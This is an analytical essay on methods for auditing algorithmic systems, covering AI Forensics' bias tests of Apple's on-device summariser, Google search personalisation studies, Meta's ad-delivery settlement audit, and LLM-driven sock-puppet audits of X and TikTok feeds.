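In December 2024, within days of the summaries' UK launch, an iPhone alert credited to BBC News read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom prosecutors had charged with murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, was alive and in custody. The BBC complained and Apple declined to comment, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*.

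The public evidence was a screenshot. heise online's *False information from Apple Intelligence* pointed out that it did not make clear which headline the model had condensed. TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself* said only that the alert went to "an unknown number of people". Nobody outside Apple could therefore work out how common such errors were.

Other errors came to light in the same haphazard way. *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* (Willison, 2024) credits one person, Ken Schwencke, with catching "Netanyahu arrested", the feature's summary of a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant. In January 2025 an alert stated that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, but the story was about a Brazilian player, according to MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025).

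Apple first promised a clearer label and asked users to report any "unexpected notification summary", as MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025) describes. It then turned off summaries for news apps on 16 January 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Apple Intelligence* entry. They returned that September with iOS 26. Users who enable them now see a warning that summarisation "may change the meaning of the original headlines" (Ars Technica, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*).

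User reports catch some errors. The Mangione alert was startling, and anyone who opened the article could see that it was false. But few users would report an error in a dull, plausible summary, and none would report a summary with no errors.

### What AI Forensics tested

AI Forensics, a non-profit, looked for patterns that users would not report. For *On-Device Foundational Biases*, published on 12 February 2026, it built an app on Apple's Foundation Models framework, which lets outside developers send text to the model on the device. The auditors could write their own inputs and collect thousands of summaries without seeing anyone's messages. Press accounts mention "more than 10,000" summaries in total, but AI Forensics reports far larger figures, including 70,000 scenarios in one experiment.

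The ethnicity experiment used 200 invented news stories. The auditors wrote four versions of each story, changing only the protagonist's ethnicity, and had the model summarise every version ten times. This produced 8,000 summaries, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. The summaries mentioned the protagonist's ethnicity 53% of the time when the protagonist was White, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian.

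The 2,000 summaries for each ethnicity include ten of each story version, so they provide less information than 2,000 independent observations. In the worst case, all ten runs of a version would agree, and each group would have only 200 independent observations. The 11-point gap between White and Black protagonists would then be a little over twice its standard error, just enough to suggest a real difference. The 36-point gap between White and Asian protagonists would still be far too large to attribute to chance.

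For the pronoun experiment, the auditors wrote 70,000 scenarios, each describing two people with different jobs and then using a "he" or "she" that could refer to either. A faithful summary would keep the pronoun ambiguous. Apple's model tied it to one of the two people in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes, such as "she" for the nurse and "he" for the surgeon. About 36,000 summaries made the stereotyped choice, 18,000 made the opposite one and 16,000 kept the ambiguity. The sample is large enough to rule out chance, though the scenarios probably share a limited number of sentence patterns.

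The sender knew who "she" was, but the model's choices closely tracked the share of women in each US profession. Those choices could be defended as sensible guesses, since a system that always guesses the nurse will be right about most women in these messages. However, it will also be wrong about every female surgeon, so its errors are concentrated on people in jobs that are unusual for their gender.

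The social-association experiment used 900 scenarios covering eight characteristics, including age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. In one scenario, two clients took a test and one tested positive. The text did not identify which, but the summary attributed the positive result to the gay client. In another, the summary identified the panellist with short stature as the one who didn't know the topic. AI Forensics ran the same scenarios on Gemma3-1B, a Google model that anyone can download and that has about a third as many parameters as Apple's.

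| | Apple's model | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that invented an association | 15% | 6% |
| Share of those that followed a stereotype | 72% | 59% |
| Stereotyped inventions per 100 scenarios | 10.8 | 3.5 |

The last row follows from the other two. The difference in the first row is solid, with about 135 invented associations from Apple's model and 54 from Gemma. The difference in the second is less certain because these counts are small, and 59% of 54 is close enough to half that Gemma's invented associations may not lean towards stereotypes at all. Apple's 135 cases also average only about 17 per characteristic, too few to tell whether the model treats religion worse than age, for example. Still, the comparison shows that a model doesn't need to be large to preserve a text's ambiguity.

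### Why checking one summary at a time fails

The ethnicity experiment supports an argument about auditing in general, which runs as follows.

1. A short summary has to leave things out. If a story doesn't turn on the protagonist's ethnicity, a summary may mention it or drop it.
2. The four versions of each story differ only in the protagonist's ethnicity.
3. A model that treated the versions alike would mention ethnicity equally often in all four, apart from chance.
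4. Apple's model mentioned it in 53% of summaries about White protagonists and 89% of those about Asian protagonists, a difference that chance can't explain.
5. The model therefore treats the versions differently, even though every one of the 8,000 summaries may be acceptable.

A checker who compares each summary with its story could pass them all and report perfect faithfulness. A more accurate checker would also miss the skew, because no single summary contains an error. The skew appears only when someone groups the results by ethnicity and compares the rates.

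The first premise is the easiest to dispute. An editor might say that a summary should mention ethnicity only when it matters to the story. If it mattered in none of the 200 stories, every mention would then be an error, and a checker could find each one by looking at one summary at a time. But the checker would report an overall error rate of 73%, the average of the four groups, and would still have to compare the groups to discover that their rates differ.

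The pattern can also be defended. People tend to leave out what their listeners already assume, and a reader who takes an unlabelled person to be White loses little when the summary drops "White". The model may well have learned the habit from human writing. But the omission can mislead readers who don't share the assumption. Suppose someone receives summaries of 100 arrest reports, half about White people and half about Hispanic people, and every report states the person's ethnicity. At the audit's rates, the summaries would label about 27 of the White people and 43 of the Hispanic people. A reader who went by the labels would conclude that about six in ten of those arrested were Hispanic.

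The experiment compares groups of people who appear in the stories, since the model received no profile of the reader. Users could still be treated differently, because a person whose news and messages mostly concern Asian people would see more ethnic labels than someone who mostly reads about White people.

The argument applies less fully to the other two experiments. A summary that attributes the positive test to the gay client makes a claim the text doesn't support. A careful checker can catch that in a single summary, but would need to compare many summaries to see that such claims usually follow stereotypes.

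Apple's published evaluation judged summaries one at a time. In *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter and colleagues, 2024), Apple's trained graders rated each summary as good, neutral or poor on readability, completeness, agreement with the original, adherence to instructions and harmfulness. A summary counted as good only if it was good on all five, and as poor if poor on any. For notifications, 74.9% were good and 10.0% were poor. Graders had to mark down details the model had inferred, so they should have caught an invented link between "she" and the nurse. But a summary that kept "Asian" or dropped "White" could still have been rated good on all five. The graders' scores therefore could not have shown this skew, though Apple may have run paired tests like those of AI Forensics without publishing them.

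### From constructed stories to real notifications

AI Forensics concedes that its scenarios are synthetic and that real messages may not contain such ambiguous pronouns. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial gender biases* calls the pronouns the biggest flaw in the research. *Bias in Language Models* (2025) provides evidence for this kind of doubt. It compared three standard bias measures, which are based on the next word a model predicts, with bias in more realistic output such as bedtime stories and English exercises. The standard measures did not correlate significantly with the realistic ones, and the two agreed on which model was least biased no more often than chance.

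AI Forensics' tests are closer to real use than those standard measures because the model had to summarise a short text, as it does in the product. But the inputs were constructed, so the 77% failure rate doesn't measure how often the feature distorts messages in real use. If one message in 1,000 contained an ambiguous pronoun of this kind, a 77% failure rate would put an invented link in fewer than one summary in 1,000, though that could still be a great many summaries on hundreds of millions of devices.

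Real notifications are harder to compare because two of them almost never differ only in someone's ethnicity. If an auditor found that summaries mentioned ethnicity more often for Asian people, they couldn't tell whether the model or the stories were responsible. AI Forensics ran one test on real text, using 200 BBC headlines. The summaries kept women's first names in 80% of cases and men's in 69%, and they more often referred to men by surname alone. Famous politicians often go by their surnames and many of them are men, so this gap is hard to interpret unless the auditor tries the same headline with a man's name and a woman's.

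A more serious doubt is that AI Forensics tested the model underneath the live feature, so its percentages may not hold for the summaries that Apple's software displays. Gunter and colleagues found it difficult to get the basic on-device model to follow Apple's specification for summaries, so they trained an adapter, a small add-on that specialises the model for one task. Apple's report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) confirms that Apple's own features use adapters, while the framework offers developers the three-billion-parameter model for their own apps. The percentages apply more directly to other companies' apps that use the framework to summarise text.

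The adapter could make the results better or worse. To train it, Gunter and colleagues had Apple's larger server model write example summaries, then used automatic filters to remove bad ones, including those the original text didn't support. This probably reduces invented associations. It would do little about uneven mentions of ethnicity, because the filter checks each example separately and "an Asian man" passes whenever the original contains those words. If the server model kept "Asian" more often than "White", the adapter would learn to do the same. An auditor could find out by sending the 200 stories to a few iPhones as ordinary messages and recording the summaries that appear. Capturing text from a screen is slower than calling the framework, but a gap of 36 points would show up in a few hundred summaries.

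Apple does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. In June 2026 it repeated a general commitment to "avoid perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases" and announced new on-device models with three billion and 20 billion parameters. Human graders preferred the smaller model on 45.6% of general text prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 23.3%, but these preferences don't measure how either model treats ethnicity. Apple released its major software updates for the year on 14 September, seven months after the audit, so the February percentages describe a model that has already been replaced on newer devices.

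## Audits of personalised search and advertising

AI Forensics tested Apple's model on invented stories, so its results cannot show how much the summaries on real people's phones differ, or why. Researchers faced a similar problem with search engines more than a decade ago. Two people who type the same words into Google may see different links, but some of the links would differ even if Google had no data about either person.

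### Subtracting chance from search results

Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues used control accounts to separate personalisation from chance in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), an extended version of a 2013 paper. They recruited 200 Google users through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and had each person's browser run the same 80 searches through a server the researchers controlled. For each search, the server ran the same query at the same time from two new accounts with almost no history.

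These two control accounts gave Google very little to personalise, so the researchers treated any difference between the accounts' results as noise. They measured the percentage of positions at which users' results differed from a control account's, then subtracted the percentage at which the two control accounts differed from each other. They attributed the remaining difference to personalisation. It was 11.7 percentage points on Google and 15.8 points in a parallel test with 100 Bing users. Results near the top of the page varied less than those further down. On Google, results varied most for shops such as Gap and Home Depot and for "greece" and "human rights", and least for "what is gout" and "what is lupus".

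The researchers also tried to keep the noise low in the first place.

| Source of noise | Precaution |
|---|---|
| Google updates its index of the web all the time | All accounts ran each search simultaneously |
| Data centres hold slightly different versions of the index | All searches went to the same Google address |
| Google uses internet addresses to guess locations | All searches came from the same small range of addresses |
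| One search can affect the next | The accounts waited 11 minutes between searches |
| Google tries out changes on some of its users | None, but the control accounts measured the effect |

The waiting time between searches came from an experiment in which one search affected the results of the next. When someone in Boston searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, Google's results included the chain's shops in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after ten minutes. In a chatbot, earlier messages can affect answers for as long as the conversation lasts, so an auditor has to start a new conversation for each question.

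One difference between the users and the controls remained. Google rejected encrypted searches that came through the researchers' server, so real users searched over an unencrypted connection while the control accounts used an encrypted one. In a pilot test, the average overlap in links (the number on both pages divided by the number on either) was 0.998 between two encrypted browsers and 0.95 between an encrypted and an unencrypted one. Encryption therefore affected which links appeared more than noise did. Hannák and colleagues judged that noise mattered more, but that is true only of the order of the links, which varied a good deal even between the encrypted browsers. Some of the 11.7 points may therefore come from the connection. Google also switched off some personalisation for unencrypted searches, which would make the estimate too low. A third control account with an unencrypted connection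 would have helped to separate these effects.

To find out which traits Google used, the researchers created artificial accounts that differed in one trait at a time. The gender experiment used male, female and "other" accounts, with a second female account as the control. Each account ran 120 searches a day for 30 days. Only location and being logged in changed the results measurably. Age, gender and artificial browsing histories had no effect beyond the noise. Most of the personalisation that real users saw on Google also seemed to be geographical. Their searches all came from the same internet address, so Google presumably got their locations from their accounts.

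These results describe Google in 2012 and 2013. A new account with an artificial history is a poor substitute for one that somebody has used for years, which is also a problem for auditors who use sock puppets to study social feeds. The control account is still a useful method, and auditors of chatbots can get a similar measure of noise by asking the same question repeatedly.

The subtraction itself needs some care when the outcome is a yes-or-no feature of a text. Suppose an auditor records whether a chatbot's explanation of the stroke trial mentions dizziness. If the share of explanations that mention it is p for control accounts and q for real users, then

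extra disagreement = (p − q) × (2p − 1)

If explanations mention dizziness 90% of the time for controls (p) and 80% of the time for a user (q), two controls disagree 18% of the time and the user and a control disagree 26% of the time. The difference is eight points, slightly less than the true gap of ten. But if p is 50%, the difference is zero whatever q is. Two controls would disagree half the time, and so would a control and a user whose explanations never mentioned dizziness. An auditor of explanations should therefore compare p and q directly.

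### Identical targeting, different audiences

Hannák and colleagues recorded what each user saw for a given search. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads and recorded which users saw each one.

Two decisions determine who sees an ad. The advertiser first sets the targeting, for example all adults in one state. Whenever Facebook then has space to show one of those adults an ad, it holds an automatic auction between the advertisers who want to reach that person. According to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Facebook's owner Meta ranks the competing ads as follows:

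total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to click on the ad or take another action the advertiser wants. Suppose a logging company bids $10 per click for a job ad with a quality score worth 5 cents. If Meta predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click, the ad is worth 25 cents for a man and 15 cents for a woman. The job ad would beat a rival ad worth 20 cents in every auction for a man and lose to it in every auction for a woman, so its audience would be entirely male even though the company had targeted everyone.

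Ali and colleagues tested from outside whether a platform's ad delivery depends on an ad's content. They ran pairs of ads with the same targeting and budget but different content. Both ads competed for the same people, so if the platform ignored content, men would make up about the same share of each audience. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female.

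The budgets have to match because an ad's budget alone can change who sees it. When the researchers ran identical ads with different budgets, the share of men in the audience ranged from over 55% at the lowest budget to under 45% at the highest. The low-budget ads probably lost more auctions for women because other advertisers were bidding more to reach women.

Another possible explanation was that men had clicked on an ad when it first appeared and Facebook had responded by showing it to more men. To test this, the researchers used pictures that were more than 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but software could still read the picture. Facebook still delivered the ads to significantly different audiences depending on which invisible picture they contained. Viewers' reactions could not explain the difference, so Facebook's software must have classified the pictures automatically.

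Ali and colleagues point out that their results apply only to the ads they bought. The experiment also doesn't show whether Facebook's predictions were wrong, and perhaps fewer women would have clicked on the lumber ads. But a woman who wanted such a job would have been less likely to hear about it, and she could hardly complain about an ad she had never seen. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, recommends asking users which ads for economic opportunities they want, instead of letting the platform judge what is relevant to them.

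### The settlement between the Justice Department and Meta

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta for discrimination in housing ads and settled the case at the same time. Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which adjusts who sees a housing ad while the ad is running. The settlement set up a rare court-supervised audit of a personalised system, with a numerical measure, agreed targets and an outside reviewer.

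The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone in the eligible audience to whom Meta shows the housing ad at least once. Meta compares the two by counting impressions, meaning single displays of an ad:

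variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

There are two groups for sex and four for race (African American, Hispanic, white and other). Imana and colleagues give an example in which men have an eligible share of 50% but receive 40% of an ad's impressions. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%, which is the share of impressions Meta would have to move from women to men to match the eligible shares.

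The eligible shares weight each person by the number of ads they saw in the past 30 days. If 500 men and 500 women are eligible but the women saw twice as many ads, the women's eligible share is two-thirds, and an ad that goes to women twice as often as to men has a variance of zero. This weighting is reasonable if the aim is to correct what Meta's software does to one particular ad, since heavy users see more of every ad. It is less suitable for an advertiser who wants to reach the whole population equally. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google and wanted half of its audience to be women. They found that the ads consistently went more to users whom Google had labelled male.

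Meta's system reduces variance by changing the advertiser's bid. In the logging example, raising the bid for a woman from $10 to $16 would make the ad worth 21 cents, just enough to beat the rival. But the software doesn't receive any individual's sex or race. It uses a numerical summary of the viewer to predict whether a higher or lower bid would bring the ad's audience closer to the eligible audience. To measure the result, Meta takes people's sex from their profiles and estimates their race from their surname and postcode. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) announced that Meta had extended the system to job and credit ads in the United States, which the settlement did not require.

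A minimum share of housing ads must have a variance of at most 10%, and a smaller share at most 5%, so an individual ad may exceed both limits. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) compares these targets with the results for May to August 2024.

| Variance limit | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
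| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets. They still allow the variance by estimated race to exceed 10% for almost a fifth of the ads.

### What the outside reviewer could check

Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta had to send Guidehouse a compliance report and the data needed to check it. If Meta missed its targets in two consecutive periods, the parties could begin a dispute process that might end in court.

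Guidehouse recalculated the variance of each housing ad from totals that Meta supplied, and its results matched Meta's exactly on all eight measures. This confirms that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but both calculations would be wrong if the totals were wrong. Guidehouse had no data on individual users for the period, so it tested Meta's method on artificial data. In those tests, the results were sensitive to how certain Meta had to be before it assigned someone to a racial group.

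Sampling adds some uncertainty. Meta estimates the eligible shares from about 6,000 users at a time, and Guidehouse considered a minimum of 4,500 sufficient because it meets a common standard of a five-point margin of error. That standard is too loose for an audit with a 5% limit. A sample of 4,500 actually has a margin of about 1.5 points if every user counts equally, but the margin would be wider here because heavy users count more.

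The calculation for sex also leaves out people whose sex Meta doesn't know. According to Corpus and Koenecke, people without a gender label on Google are more likely to have little online activity, which is associated with low income and education, or to be non-binary. An auditor who compared explanations only between labelled groups could miss poor service to unlabelled people, about whom the system knows least.

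Unlike Guidehouse, Imana and colleagues ran test ads, buying the same ads with and without the Variance Reduction System. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. They then split an ad's budget between separate campaigns for different groups. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost, so balanced delivery does not seem to require the extra cost.

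Imana and colleagues also found three weaknesses in the settlement's measure:

- It counts impressions rather than people, so Meta can balance an ad by showing it again to people who have already seen it.
- It allows Meta to balance an ad by taking impressions away. If 600 men and 400 women see an ad, cutting the men to 400 removes the imbalance without informing a single extra woman.
- It counts all ads equally. Suppose 917 of 1,000 ads have 2,000 impressions each and meet the 10% limit for sex, while the other 83 have a million impressions each and do not. Meta would meet its target of 91.7% even though about 98% of the impressions belonged to unbalanced ads.

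In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Its web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the most recent from October 2024 and revised that December. The four-month schedule implies about five more by June 2026, but none appears to be public. Neither side appears to have announced an extension or said whether Meta will keep the system now that the scheduled term is over. Corpus and Koenecke, who presented their work in June 2026, describe it as still operating. Outsiders can still test it by buying paired ads, which requires no data from Meta beyond what any advertiser receives.

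### Why counting views is not enough

Hannák and colleagues studied who saw existing web pages, and Guidehouse studied who saw existing housing ads. They could do this without checking whether the pages were accurate or reading the ads. A tailored explanation is a new text, so an auditor also has to judge its content.

Suppose 1,000 people under 60 and 1,000 people over 60 ask a chatbot about the stroke trial, and all get an explanation. The variance is zero by the settlement's measure if each person counts equally. But the chatbot might mention the dizziness to 90% of the younger people and only 60% of the older ones, who are probably at greater risk from a fall.

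An auditor could try to adapt the measure by treating the dizziness warning like an ad and counting who receives it. The younger group gets 900 of the 1,500 warnings, or 60%, but makes up 50% of the eligible people, so the variance is 10%. If the chatbot instead warned only 9% of the younger people and 6% of the older ones, the younger group would still get 60% of the warnings and the variance would still be 10%, although more than 90% of each group would get no warning. The auditor therefore has to report the share of each group that is warned as well as the variance.

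Explanations can be unfaithful even if both groups receive a claim at equal rates. If the chatbot wrongly told everyone that the drug halves the risk of stroke, the rates would be equal but both groups would be misinformed. The settlement could use the eligible audience as its baseline because it only concerned how Meta distributed the ads. The baseline for an explanation has to include the source and the list of facts that each reader needs.

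Counting facts in a text is also less reliable than counting impressions. Meta's software can record each time it displays an ad, but an AI judge has to recognise the dizziness warning in whatever words the chatbot uses. Suppose 90% of the explanations for doctors and 90% of those for children contain the warning. If the judge recognises every mention of "dizziness" but misses a tenth of the children's warnings because they say "wobbly", it will report 90% for doctors and 81% for children, a gap caused entirely by the judge's errors. Before comparing groups, an auditor has to check the judge against human readers separately for each style of explanation.

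A list of expected facts also can't cover everything a chatbot might invent. An ad platform can only deliver ads that advertisers have submitted, whereas a chatbot could tell one patient that the drug is safe with grapefruit juice and never write that sentence again. To find such an error, the auditor also has to check every claim in the sampled explanations.

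## Simulated users on X

A social feed selects posts based on what an account has already read, liked and skipped, so auditing what it shows a certain kind of user requires an account with that user's habits. Auditors usually create one by running sock puppets, which are fake accounts that imitate a user's behavior. Ali and colleagues didn't need such accounts because they could buy ads and let Facebook choose who saw them.

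### From scripts to language models

A simple sock puppet follows a script. For *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a program on computers in Kyrgyzstan opened YouTube, searched, watched videos and recorded the recommendations. The researchers used each account only once, so that no run could affect the next. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara set the political leanings of 120 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, by choosing whom they followed. Thirty followed left-leaning accounts, 30 right-leaning ones, 30 a balance of the two and 30 nobody. None followed accounts on unrelated subjects such as football or cooking, which kept other interests from affecting the comparison but made the accounts unlike those of most people on X.

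When accounts follow a script, the auditor knows what each one was told to do and can change one thing at a time, but the behaviour is crude. For example, some accounts in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) watched a video for longer if its hashtags included words such as "cat" or "gaming", whereas a person who likes cats still scrolls past many cat videos.

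Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier audits, which had found that following a creator changed the feed most. More than three years later, they found that watching videos for longer had the largest effect. But when they requested the accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that people used only through the website. TikTok's recommendation system may therefore have ignored some of the actions the audit compared.

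Real users behave realistically, but an auditor can't change their age or erase their past. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) describes a compromise in which several bots first watch the same sequence of videos, so that YouTube has the same history for each. One bot then continues with the videos a real user chose, while the others pick from the recommendations by fixed rules. The difference in how partisan their viewing becomes is an estimate of how much the user's own choices contributed.

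Another compromise is to have a language model read each post and choose a reaction. This is more flexible than matching hashtags, and the auditor still writes the model's instructions.

### Holding behaviour fixed

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran simulated users on X just after the 2024 US presidential election for *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They wrote 14 personas, each a prompt giving an age, gender, race, home city, level of education and political type. They took the demographic details from US census figures and the political types from a Pew Research Center classification, which runs from "Faith and Flag Conservatives" to "Progressive Left".

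They planned 80 accounts per persona, or 1,120 in total. For each persona, 20 accounts kept the persona's own details as a baseline, 20 showed X a different age, 20 a different gender and 20 a different location. X received the age as a birth date at registration and could infer gender from the display name and location from the IP address. Many accounts failed X's verification at the start, so only 826 ran, for a median of 12 days between 5 and 28 November.

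Each account had eight scheduled ten-minute sessions a day, four in the For You feed and four in the Following feed. X's algorithm selects and ranks the posts in For You, while Following shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. GPT-4o received the text of each post along with the persona and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts recorded more than 200,000 exposures to posts.

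The prompt stayed the same in all four conditions. If the persona was a 40-year-old man, GPT-4o went on acting as a 40-year-old man even when X saw a woman's name. Morosini and colleagues call the prompt a behaviour policy, written π. If s₀ and s₁ are two values of a signal that X can see, such as two ages, and Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, then

effect of the signal = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

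where E is the average over many accounts. Most audits compare different kinds of users, so the behaviour changes along with the signal:

usual comparison = E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀]

Suppose Ana is 25 and skips politics, while Bob is 55 and reads a lot of it. The table gives invented shares of political posts in the feed for each combination of age and reading habit, including the two that don't exist in real life.

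| | Platform sees age 25 | Platform sees age 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves like Ana | 20% | 24% |
| Behaves like Bob | 40% | 44% |

The real Ana and the real Bob differ by 24 points. Four of those points come from the age visible to the platform and 20 from behaviour. Sock puppets can fill in the two missing combinations, which pair each user's age with the other's behaviour.

The agent's policy is fixed, but its actions depend on what X shows it. If X shows an account more angry posts because of its birth date, the agent reacts to those posts, and its reactions affect what X shows next. The estimate includes this feedback loop, as it should, because a real user of that age would also experience it.

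### What the For You feed added

Morosini and colleagues first compared the Following and For You feeds. An AI judge labelled posts as political, left-leaning, right-leaning or polarising (setting groups against each other in moral terms), and a standard classifier scored toxicity. The last three columns show the relative change from Following to For You.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Share of For You feed | Change, all accounts | Change, left-leaning personas | Change, right-leaning personas |
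|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

Chance could explain the changes of −6.1%, −1.4% and −4.0%, but not the others. The increase in toxic posts is large in relative terms but amounts to about 1.5 extra posts in every 100.

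The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison measures the effect of switching feeds rather than of ranking alone. Simply adding those posts would probably show both left- and right-leaning personas more posts from the other side. That could explain why left-leaning personas saw more right-leaning posts, but not why right-leaning personas saw fewer left-leaning ones.

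*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with real people, in which active US users were randomly assigned to the chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users' political opinions more conservative. This result concerns users' opinions rather than the content of their feeds, but it makes it less likely that X shows the rightward tilt only to bots.

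### Effects that cancel in the average

Morosini and colleagues also counted posts by authors with an above-median number of followers. Across all accounts, the For You feed contained 3.4% more of these posts than the Following feed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But it contained 38.4% more for right-leaning personas and 11.0% fewer for left-leaning ones, and neither difference is plausibly due to chance. An auditor who looked only at the average would have concluded that the algorithm neither promoted nor demoted popular authors.

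The same problem arises with age, gender and location. To measure their effects, the researchers subtracted each type of post's share of the Following feed from its share of the For You feed, for each account on each day. They tested the effect of each of the three signals on each of six types of post, averaged over all personas, and two of the 18 effects were statistically significant. An older age raised the difference for toxic posts by 0.80 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered it for polarising posts by 1.60 points. About one of 18 tests should be significant by chance, and neither effect remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

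The researchers then estimated the effects separately for each persona, which gave 252 results. Of these, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 13 expected by chance. For each of the six types of post, they also rejected the hypothesis that every persona-level effect was zero. For left-leaning posts, none of the three average effects was significant, but seven of the persona-level effects were, some positive and others negative.

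Effects in opposite directions cancel out in the average, as opposite slants do. Morosini and colleagues conclude that audits that average over different kinds of users may miss discrimination against some of them.

That conclusion is arithmetically correct, but the evidence that it happened with these signals is weaker than the evidence about popular authors. Each persona-level comparison has only about 15 accounts on each side, so its margin of error is more than four times the pooled estimate's. Each persona's three comparisons also share one baseline group, so an unusual one would make all three conditions look different. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory.

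The design also partly explains the mixture of positive and negative effects. The gender condition replaced a man's name with a woman's for eight personas and a woman's with a man's for six. If X showed all women slightly more left-leaning posts, the effect would be positive for the first eight and negative for the other six. The pooled analysis accounts for the direction of each change and found no effect of gender, so this is probably not the whole explanation. But that analysis treats a change from 18–29 to 30–49 the same as one from 18–29 to over 65, which could make a real effect of age harder to detect.

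A second, unchanged group for each persona would help, like the second control account in Hannák and colleagues' search audit. If comparing two identical groups also produced twice as many significant results as expected, the persona-level findings would mean little. One persona accidentally had nearly such a group, because its original and "different" locations were both in California and the researchers' connection service controlled only the state.

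### Why duration matters

A platform has little data on a new account. On the first day of the X audit, the For You feed contained 21.7% fewer left-leaning posts than the Following feed, a statistically significant difference. Over the first week, the difference was 6.2% and no longer significant. The surplus of posts by popular authors fell from 14.5% to 3.3%. Data from only the first day would have produced two significant findings that a week of data did not support. The estimates barely changed after the first week.

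Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, built up their accounts' histories deliberately. They ran 68 accounts with interests in the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics. The process had three stages:

1. Each account searched for its topic and watched, liked and bookmarked at least 25 videos that matched its opinion, such as videos arguing that the earth is flat.
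2. It then waited a day, so that TikTok could take the history into account.
3. For the next nine or 15 days, it spent up to an hour a day in the For You feed. GPT-4.1 read each video's description and a transcript of its sound, and decided whether the account should watch it in full or skip it.

Thirty-two accounts started with only their polarising topic but also watched any cooking videos that appeared later. Over 15 days, the eight US politics accounts received 5,117 political videos, the eight flat-earth accounts 735 videos on their topic, the vaccination accounts 126 and the climate accounts six. The number of flat-earth videos grew at first, but cooking videos began to dominate after five days. An auditor who watched only the first four days might have reported that TikTok was drawing people into a conspiracy theory, but from day ten the same auditor might have seen mostly cooking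 videos.

The accounts caused some of this, because they rewarded every cooking video but skipped videos that disagreed with their opinion. TikTok may have supplied what they rewarded most often. Cooking is also a very popular subject. Pecher and colleagues reply that popularity can't be the whole explanation, because vaccination and US politics have similarly popular hashtags and TikTok treated them very differently.

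Four more accounts watched political videos from both sides equally. Over nine days in January 2026, the share of videos in their feeds that were critical of right-wing politics rose from roughly 85% to 90% (from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale from −1, all critical, to +1, all supportive). Four accounts are too few to say much about TikTok in general, and news events may have contributed to the change. Pecher and colleagues think establishing a long-term drift would take months.

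A chatbot that remembers past conversations could change in a similar way. An auditor who opens a new account and asks one question about the stroke trial learns only how the chatbot answers new users.

### Whether simulated users stand in for real ones

The fourteen personas are not a representative sample of X users. Four belong to Pew's "Outsider Left", a group that makes up 10% of the US public, while none belongs to the "Stressed Sideliners", the 15% of adults who mostly ignore politics. The average increase in toxic posts came entirely from the eight left-leaning personas, so it would have been smaller with more right-leaning ones.

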